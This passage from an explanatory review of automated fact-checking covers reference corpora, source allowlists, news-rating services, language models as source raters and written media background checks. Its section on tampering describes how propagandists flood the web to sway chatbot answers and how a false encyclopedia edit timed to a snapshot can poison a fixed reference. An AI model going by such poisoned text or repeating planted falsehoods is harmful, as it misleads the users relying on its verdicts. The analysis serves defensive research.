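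Accuracy fell from 81 to 62 percent on FEVER, from 74 to 57 percent on FEVER 2.0 and from 65 to 36 percent on AVeriTeC. The table shows which claims caused these drops.

| Correct label | Right with picked evidence | Right with full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
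| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| AVeriTeC, supported or refuted | 59 of 87 | 34 of 87 |
| AVeriTeC, other labels | 6 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the loss came from claims that Wikipedia supposedly can't settle. The small collections had nothing on the subjects of 39 of these 65 claims, so the model abstained. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the model based verdicts on them. Of its 51 errors on these claims, 48 were definite verdicts.

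This makes Stammbach and colleagues' results less reassuring. A checker tends to abstain when its reference is about something else, but it may give a false verdict when the reference discusses the subject without settling the claim. If the encyclopedia has a long article on a lighthouse but doesn't name its last keeper, the checker might give a verdict of "refuted" to a site that names the keeper. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the extra verdicts had real support, so some of the labels could be wrong rather than the verdicts.

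The AVeriTeC result is harder to interpret because both the kind and the amount of evidence changed. The annotators' answers are short and written with the claim in mind, while archived pages are long and messy. The archive was also missing at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims that had them. Missing pages can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, though, because correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every cited page present.

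More searching didn't recover the lost accuracy. An agent version of the checker chose its own searches and used about eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, with a plausible range from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 higher. Small differences in the study are weak evidence, because repeating the single search over the full collections changed accuracy by two to five points. The main experiment also used claims that the team had already seen while developing the system, and the searches all relied on one fairly small model.

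Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found a similar dependence with other models. Replacing retrieved evidence with annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across four benchmarks. A checker's score on one benchmark also predicted little about its score on another. The best checker on SciFact had an F1 score of 0.70 there but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which compares social media posts about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts. Both scores weight all labels equally.

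On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence made verdicts less accurate. The larger Llama model was right on 54 percent of claims when it saw only the claim, and on 35 percent when it also saw abstracts retrieved by a BM25 search. The claims come from posts in everyday language and share few words with the abstracts needed to check them, so a word-based search often returns the wrong ones. A small model trained on other ClimateCheck claims reached 62 percent without reading any evidence. It must therefore have predicted many labels from the wording of the claims alone, so a good score on this benchmark needn't reflect any skill at checking facts.

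### Choosing a reference before anyone has labelled the claims

A designer who wants to score a new kind of website usually has no labelled claims from it. Choosing the reference with text most similar to the site's claims requires no labels, but Stammbach and colleagues found that similarity was unrelated to accuracy. For each pairing of a claim set and a reference, they averaged the BM25 score of the best-matching document for each claim. The correlation between these averages and accuracy was −0.05. The scientific abstracts tended to have high similarity scores on every claim set, including those where they were nearly useless.

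The checker's confidence that it had found evidence predicted accuracy better. The checker's second step gives every sentence a probability of being evidence for or against the claim. Stammbach and colleagues averaged the highest probability for each claim over the whole set, and this average had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy. Choosing the reference with the highest average for each set picked the best single reference on five of the six sets and came within two points of the best on the other. This method's mean accuracy over the six sets was 51 percent, compared with 47 for always using Google and 37 for always using Wikipedia.

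The estimate works for a set of claims but not for individual claims. When the checker picked the most promising reference for each claim, its overall accuracy was lower, partly because it gave verdicts on claims where it should have abstained. With four references, the best of the four confidence scores is often high by luck, and averaging over hundreds of claims removes most of that luck.

A designer could also count how often the checker abstains with each reference, but the abstention rate alone is a poor guide. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence, the models abstained on 8 to 38 percent of the claims that had a definite answer. A low rate can also mean that the checker is drawing verdicts from pages that don't settle the claim. A designer can test for this by including invented claims that no reference could settle, such as what a lighthouse keeper ate on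 a particular day, and seeing whether the checker abstains.

Neither confidence nor abstention measures whether the reference is correct. The designer can use them to narrow the choice of reference, then pay people to label a small sample of claims without using any of the candidate references. With 100 labelled claims, the standard error of an accuracy near 60 percent is about five points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish abstracts from Wikipedia on SciFact, where the gap was 21 points, but not on the climate claims, where the gap was two points.

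## Who decides which sources count as trusted?

A designer who uses a fixed reference corpus has to trust whoever decided what belongs in it. People who check claims by hand need sources too, so paying them to do it doesn't remove the problem. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, spent about $7.50 per claim to have three annotators label each of the 1,913 claims in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test for fact-checkers. Before the annotators could start, the team had to choose which websites would count as evidence, and it adopted the decisions of four outside institutions.

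### An allowlist from four institutions

The claims in JSFactCheckBench come from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. It is, but a model answered that there is normally a fee. To settle such claims, the annotators could use only pages from an allowlist of 1,397 web domains. They based their verdicts on 667 pages:

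| Group | Who vetted the sites | What earns a place | Pages used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Japan's domain registry | A web address that the registry issues only to verified bodies, such as ministries, universities and companies | 539 |
| Media | The national newspaper association | Being one of 73 listed organizations, which the association's editorial standards bind | 48 |
| Companies | The Tokyo Stock Exchange | Being one of 1,029 listed companies | 8 |
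| Wikipedia references | Editors of Japanese Wikipedia | At least two citations on pages about politics, incidents, disasters or elections (322 domains) | 72 |

None of these institutions measured how often a site's claims are true. The registry, which accounts for 81 percent of the pages used, only confirms who is behind a web address. That makes a site accountable, which is a reason to expect some care, but it does little to identify conflicts of interest. For example, twelve of the 85 questions concern nuclear energy, and an electricity company's website can be used as evidence about its reactors. Another question was whether an airline's vegan meal in business class was just one banana. The airline's site is eligible as evidence, but a passenger's blog with a photograph of the meal is not.

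Niwa and colleagues left out blogs and microblogs because it is often unclear who wrote them and who is responsible for mistakes. They also excluded two fact-checking sites, because these might state the verdict on a claim, and all PDF files, because long documents would take annotators too much time. Excluding PDFs probably removed some official reports and statistics.

A list of approved sites doesn't settle which page to believe or whether any page has enough evidence to decide a claim. The annotators had an average of 9.4 approved pages per claim, but labelled 29 percent of the claims "not enough information". Six language models had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among up to ten pages.

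Because the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change, the benchmark also attaches a date to each verdict, usually the day the team collected the evidence. Telling the models this date made a significant difference for only three of the six and changed no score by more than 0.063. The date keeps a correct verdict from becoming wrong, but someone still has to collect new evidence to find out what is true today.

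Under one labelling rule, annotators label a claim that something has not happened "supported" if none of the approved pages reports that it has. This works for the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced an early start to extreme heat, because the agency's own site is on the allowlist. The rule would produce the wrong label if only unlisted sites had reported the event.

### How Wikipedia's editors judge sources

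The 322 domains in the last group depend on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, but two citations are a crude measure of that judgement. An editor may cite a site for a routine detail, or to document what a politician's own campaign said, without considering the site generally reliable.

English Wikipedia also keeps a list of sources that editors have argued about repeatedly. A source usually gets an entry after at least two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment. Editors present examples of the source's errors, corrections and treatment by other outlets, and an editor who took no part then sums up the result. The summary is supposed to reflect the strength of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, not just the number of people on each side. The main verdicts are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which means editors should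 almost always avoid the source. Editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in 2017.

Unlike a single score, this list links each verdict to the discussion behind it, so outsiders can see the reasons, and it can split a source by subject. Fox News, for example, has one entry for politics and science, another for other news and a third for talk shows. But the verdicts come from whichever volunteers choose to take part, and they may not represent readers. The list also covers only sources that someone has disputed. An absent source may be excellent, terrible or obscure, so a program that counted absence against a source could misjudge a good one.

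The verdicts also affect what Wikipedia says. If editors avoid an outlet, its version of events is less likely to enter Wikipedia, and the outlet is then more likely to disagree with Wikipedia when a system uses it as the reference. The verdict against the outlet and its disagreement with Wikipedia would both count as signs of unreliability, but they would partly come from the same decision.

### Dropping sites below a rating

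Many fact-checking systems use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organization that grades news outlets for factual reporting and political bias. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes the grades as professional ratings. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) notes that volunteers write the organization's profiles, following a published method.

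Trinh and colleagues filter search results by Media Bias/Fact Check rating before their program reaches a verdict. The program keeps outlets rated "mostly factual" or better and drops those rated "mixed" or worse. It also accepts only four bias categories: least biased, left-center, right-center and pro-science. An outlet rated plain "left" or "right" is therefore excluded even if its factual record is good. This bias filter might make the evidence more neutral, but it doesn't test accuracy.

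For a site with no rating, the program checks its web address, how long it has been publishing and, for scientific claims, whether research databases list it. Addresses ending in .edu, .gov and .org score higher, but anyone can register a .org address, so it offers much less assurance than the Japanese addresses that the registry reserves for verified organizations. Trinh and colleagues report a 12.3 percent improvement in F1 over earlier methods, but this is for their whole system, which also splits up claims and reads full pages, so it doesn't show that the filter helped.

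A softer method uses the rating as one ingredient of a score. Bukke, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection*, rank each document by

λ₁ × shared words + λ₂ × similar meaning + λ₃ × site credibility + λ₄ × closeness in date

where the four λ weights add up to 1. Credibility is about 1 for a highly rated site, 0.5 for an unrated one and 0 for a poorly rated one. They chose the middle value to avoid unfairly excluding less popular sites.

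Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and every page has a perfect date score. A highly rated newspaper that scores 0.6 on both measures of similarity gets 0.80 overall. The unrated lighthouse site, with 0.9 on both, gets 0.825 and ranks higher. A poorly rated site with the same text would get 0.70, so a well-written hoax can still score close to the newspaper.

The date score is also biased, because it compares each document's date with the median date of the documents found. This is meant to avoid confusing a current event with an older, similar one. But if most pages about the lighthouse are several years old, last month's report of its closure gets only the minimum date score.

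### How far rating services agree

The choice of rating service matters less the more the services agree. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team concluded that experts largely agree on which sites are better than others, even though the experts use different criteria. After the team statistically estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying dimension of quality explained 68 percent of the variation.

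Raters can rank sites in the same order and still disagree about which ones pass. The table shows some of the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The fact-checkers' column comes from a study in which professionals rated 60 sites. A dash means no rating was available or publishable.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
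| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| HuffPost | – | 0.83 | – | 0.52 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, the *Chicago Tribune* passes on three ratings and fails on the fourth. Fox News passes only on Ad Fontes Media's rating, by 0.01. A designer who applies the cut-off recommended for one service to another can therefore get quite a different allowlist.

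The services also rate different sites. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, had rated 8,178 when the team collected its data in 2022, and Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 1,691 of those. Gaps are especially dangerous in lists of bad sites. The Iffy index, one of the six sets, names only unreliable sites, so the team gave every unlisted site a perfect 1. Whatdoesitmean.com got a 1 this way, although fact-checkers had given it 0. Niwa and colleagues chose an allowlist because a blocklist admits every bad site that nobody has added yet.

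Lin and colleagues argue that the agreement between experts suggests real differences in quality. The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how independently the experts work. They may read the same published fact-checks, share ideas about good journalism or know one another's ratings. Averaging removes only the quirks of individual raters, and the team acknowledges that a bias common to all the services would remain in its combined score.

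### Language models as raters

A designer could ask a language model to rate the millions of sites that no rating service has covered. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

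The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but matched less often for the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32 percent of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rated 35 percent unreliable. A filter based on Llama 4 Maverick's ratings would remove more than 400 reliable sites. Both models also rated about three-quarters of the sites in Media Bias/Fact Check's middle credibility group unreliable.

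When Loru and colleagues drew equal numbers of sites from each political group, the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites from the left or centre. They think this probably happens because extreme political language and false claims often occur together in training text, so the models penalize ordinary conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary. The models' explanations commonly cited "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" as reasons for rating a site unreliable. The researchers don't take the errors as proof that the models hold partisan views.

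It is also doubtful that the models judged what they read. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 when given only a site's web address, compared with 0.86 when given the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may therefore have largely recalled each site's reputation, possibly including published ratings. A model that relies on recall would do much better on famous sites, for which a designer already has ratings, than on the obscure ones that need them. Loru and colleagues use the word *epistemia* for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible output replaces verification.

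Giving a model more to read didn't solve the problem. The team built a system in which Gemini 2.0 Flash agents read a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored five criteria separately and then gave a verdict. Fifty non-experts followed the same steps. On 27 Italian sites, the agents caught every unreliable site but had trouble with the reliable ones, while the non-experts' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. This small test suggests that models may be better than untrained readers at matching expert ratings. It can't show whether either group was better at detecting false claims, because nobody checked the articles independently.

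Earlier work found weaker agreement with experts. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an early version of ChatGPT rated more than 7,000 outlets from their names alone. Its ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.54. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) tested eight models and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information. This is useful in a filter, which can then give the outlet a neutral weight or refer it to a person.

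Pratelli and colleagues suggest giving models narrower questions. They had a model and three experts annotate 352 Italian news articles. The model agreed well with the experts on each article's type, whether it opened with a factual summary, and whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on sensational language and bias. Articles usually don't state who owns and funds the outlet, so the team left those criteria out. A model could save experts time on the simpler questions, but people would still decide which questions matter.

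### NewsGuard as rater and tester

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* describes the nine criteria that NewsGuard's journalists and editors use to score each site from 0 to 100. Some are about accuracy, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects errors. Four are about whether the site discloses who owns and finances it, who runs it, who writes its articles and which items are advertising. Sites with fewer than 60 points count as unreliable. An accurate but anonymous lighthouse site would lose points for its anonymity, so the score, like the Japanese registry's check, partly measures accountability.

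Users have been able to see these ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. A visible label leaves the decision to the user, while a filter removes a page before the user sees it. The label may have little effect, though. The same study tested NewsGuard's labels in people's web browsers and, as its title reports, found limited average effects on the quality of the news they read.

NewsGuard also runs a monthly benchmark of how chatbots respond to false claims it has identified. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots repeated such claims twice as often in August 2025 as they had a year earlier. During that year, developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web, which made them more useful but also exposed them to more false pages.

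In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false narratives that foreign states had spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back and did better than traditional search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots but also pushed back in most cases.

Results like these depend on how the tester counts refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report for NewsGuard that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Refusals matter if the aim is to inform users about censored subjects, but a chatbot that declines to answer hasn't repeated the falsehood, and a single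 failure rate doesn't separate the two outcomes.

The choice of categories matters too. In September 2026 NewsGuard audited 168 AI answers about elections and found that 48.2 percent cited a partisan site. The figure depends on which sites count as partisan, and a partisan site can still be right about the fact the chatbot cited it for.

NewsGuard sells the ratings it tests against, so it benefits financially when a test suggests that chatbots need better information about sources. This is a reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence that NewsGuard's results are wrong. The NPR experiment is somewhat reassuring because its main finding was favourable to chatbots, which is not the result a seller of ratings would most want. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings themselves. NewsGuard allowed Lin, Lasser and their colleagues to publish only five examples, and they had to leave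 its scores out of their combined ratings.

Conservative politicians in the United States accuse NewsGuard of bias against right-leaning outlets. NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical, that it applies them to every site in the same way, and that some conservative outlets score higher than some liberal ones. To test the accusation, people could check claims from left-leaning and right-leaning sites with equal scores, without knowing where the claims came from. If NewsGuard is too harsh on the right, the right-leaning sites should turn out to be more accurate. This would be a better test than comparing the two groups' average scores, which could differ because one group makes more errors.

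The dispute also affects how to interpret Loru and colleagues' finding that the models rejected right-leaning sites NewsGuard had approved. If NewsGuard is biased against the right, the models are even more biased, but if it is too lenient, some of their apparent mistakes might be correct judgments.

### Tampering with the reference

People who want an AI system to repeat a falsehood can publish it many times. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots' answers instead of persuading readers directly. Publishing at this scale can mislead a system that checks sources against each other, but it doesn't change a fixed reference corpus, so propagandists have a reason to target the corpus itself.

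Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly from an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, but a stored copy keeps any false edit that was live when the copy was made. Suppose volunteers remove a false edit after an hour and a designer copies the encyclopedia every 30 days. An edit made at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of getting into the copy, but someone who knows when the copy is made can raise that chance to nearly 1. The error then stays in the reference for 30 days, although it was on the live site for only an hour.

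A false entry makes a false claim look true and also distorts the scores of other sites. The lighthouse site matched the encyclopedia on eight of nine checkable claims. If someone falsified one of the eight matching entries, the site's agreement rate would fall from 89 to 78 percent, and a site that carried the false version would score higher.

Designers can make this harder by copying at unannounced times, comparing several copies, or accepting only text that has survived for a while. However, waiting delays true changes as much as false ones. With a one-week delay, a reference would have listed Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president until at least January 10, 2026, a week after his capture.

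Allowlists and ratings have similar weak points. A rule that admits any site with two Wikipedia citations gives people a reason to cite their own sites on Wikipedia. A good rating can outlast the newsroom that earned it if the owner sells the web address. Services can reduce these risks by checking who added a citation and reviewing a site whenever it changes owners.

### Reasons in place of a score

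An alternative is to give the system a written profile of each source. Schlichtkrull calls these profiles *media background checks* and proposed that a program retrieve evidence about a source, which a language model then uses to write the profile. The profiles cover an outlet's history, owners, funding, political leaning and past errors, with links to evidence. Media Bias/Fact Check's profile of Rebel News, a Canadian site, lists its founders, its sources of income (advertising, subscriptions and donations) and specific claims that fact-checkers found false. A reader who distrusts the rater's view of the site's politics can still look up those claims.

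A system can also use reasons to trust a source on some matters and not others. A background check on the lighthouse site might mention that the owner sells tours, which is a reason to doubt a report that the tower is open but not a report that it has closed. A score of 0.6 isn't enough to make that distinction.

Nichols and colleagues built MEDIAREF, a collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, to test how well models write background checks. Each model first wrote a profile from what it had learned in training. A search program then found passages on topics such as funding and bias, and the model revised its profile after reading each one. The team compared the results with profiles from Media Bias/Fact Check, using 42 template facts such as an outlet's usual audience. The table shows the percentage of facts on which the two profiles agreed and the percentage on which they conflicted.

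| Model | Agreed, from memory | Agreed, with documents | Conflicted, from memory | Conflicted, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9 | 28.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3 | 29.9 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8 | 27.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1 | 27.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 |

The documents added at most three points of agreement and often increased conflicts slightly. This is disappointing, since the collection included pages that the Media Bias/Fact Check profiles cite. Schlichtkrull's earlier system, using GPT-3.5, had reached 26.1 percent agreement and 6.3 percent conflict, so two years of work on the method has made little difference to these measures.

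A good profile could still score low on agreement, because a model gets no credit for true and useful facts that Media Bias/Fact Check leaves out. The test also counts any conflict as the model's mistake. Background checks give reasons instead of a score, but the experiment still needed a fixed reference to grade them, and it used Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings other systems use as a filter.

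Two of the researchers read 108 profiles without knowing which model had written each one. Most were clear and relevant, but far fewer gave specific, checkable reasons to trust or distrust the source. One profile called a site conservative without naming any position it took. Three of the 108 contradicted themselves, in two cases because the model had added new information without removing an older statement that conflicted with it. The prompt had told the models not to delete anything, so a better prompt might prevent this.

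Local newspapers fared worst. Among profiles of local outlets, 71 percent scored 0 or 1 out of 3 for informativeness, and 80 percent scored 0 or 1 for how easily a reader could verify them. Mistral 7B's profile of *The Jackson Sun* included the claim that there was no public record of it failing fact-checks, which may only mean that no fact-checker had looked. A cautious system could at least flag such a profile as uninformative, whereas a score of 0.5 might mean either mixed evidence or none.

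Nichols and colleagues measured the quality of the profiles but not whether they help a fact-checker reach better verdicts. A model might react only to words in a profile such as "conservative" or "government", much as the models in Loru and colleagues' study seemed to react to political vocabulary. Researchers could test this by giving a fact-checker the same evidence with a written profile, with a numerical rating and with neither. The evidence would include accurate pages from badly rated sites and false pages from well-rated ones.
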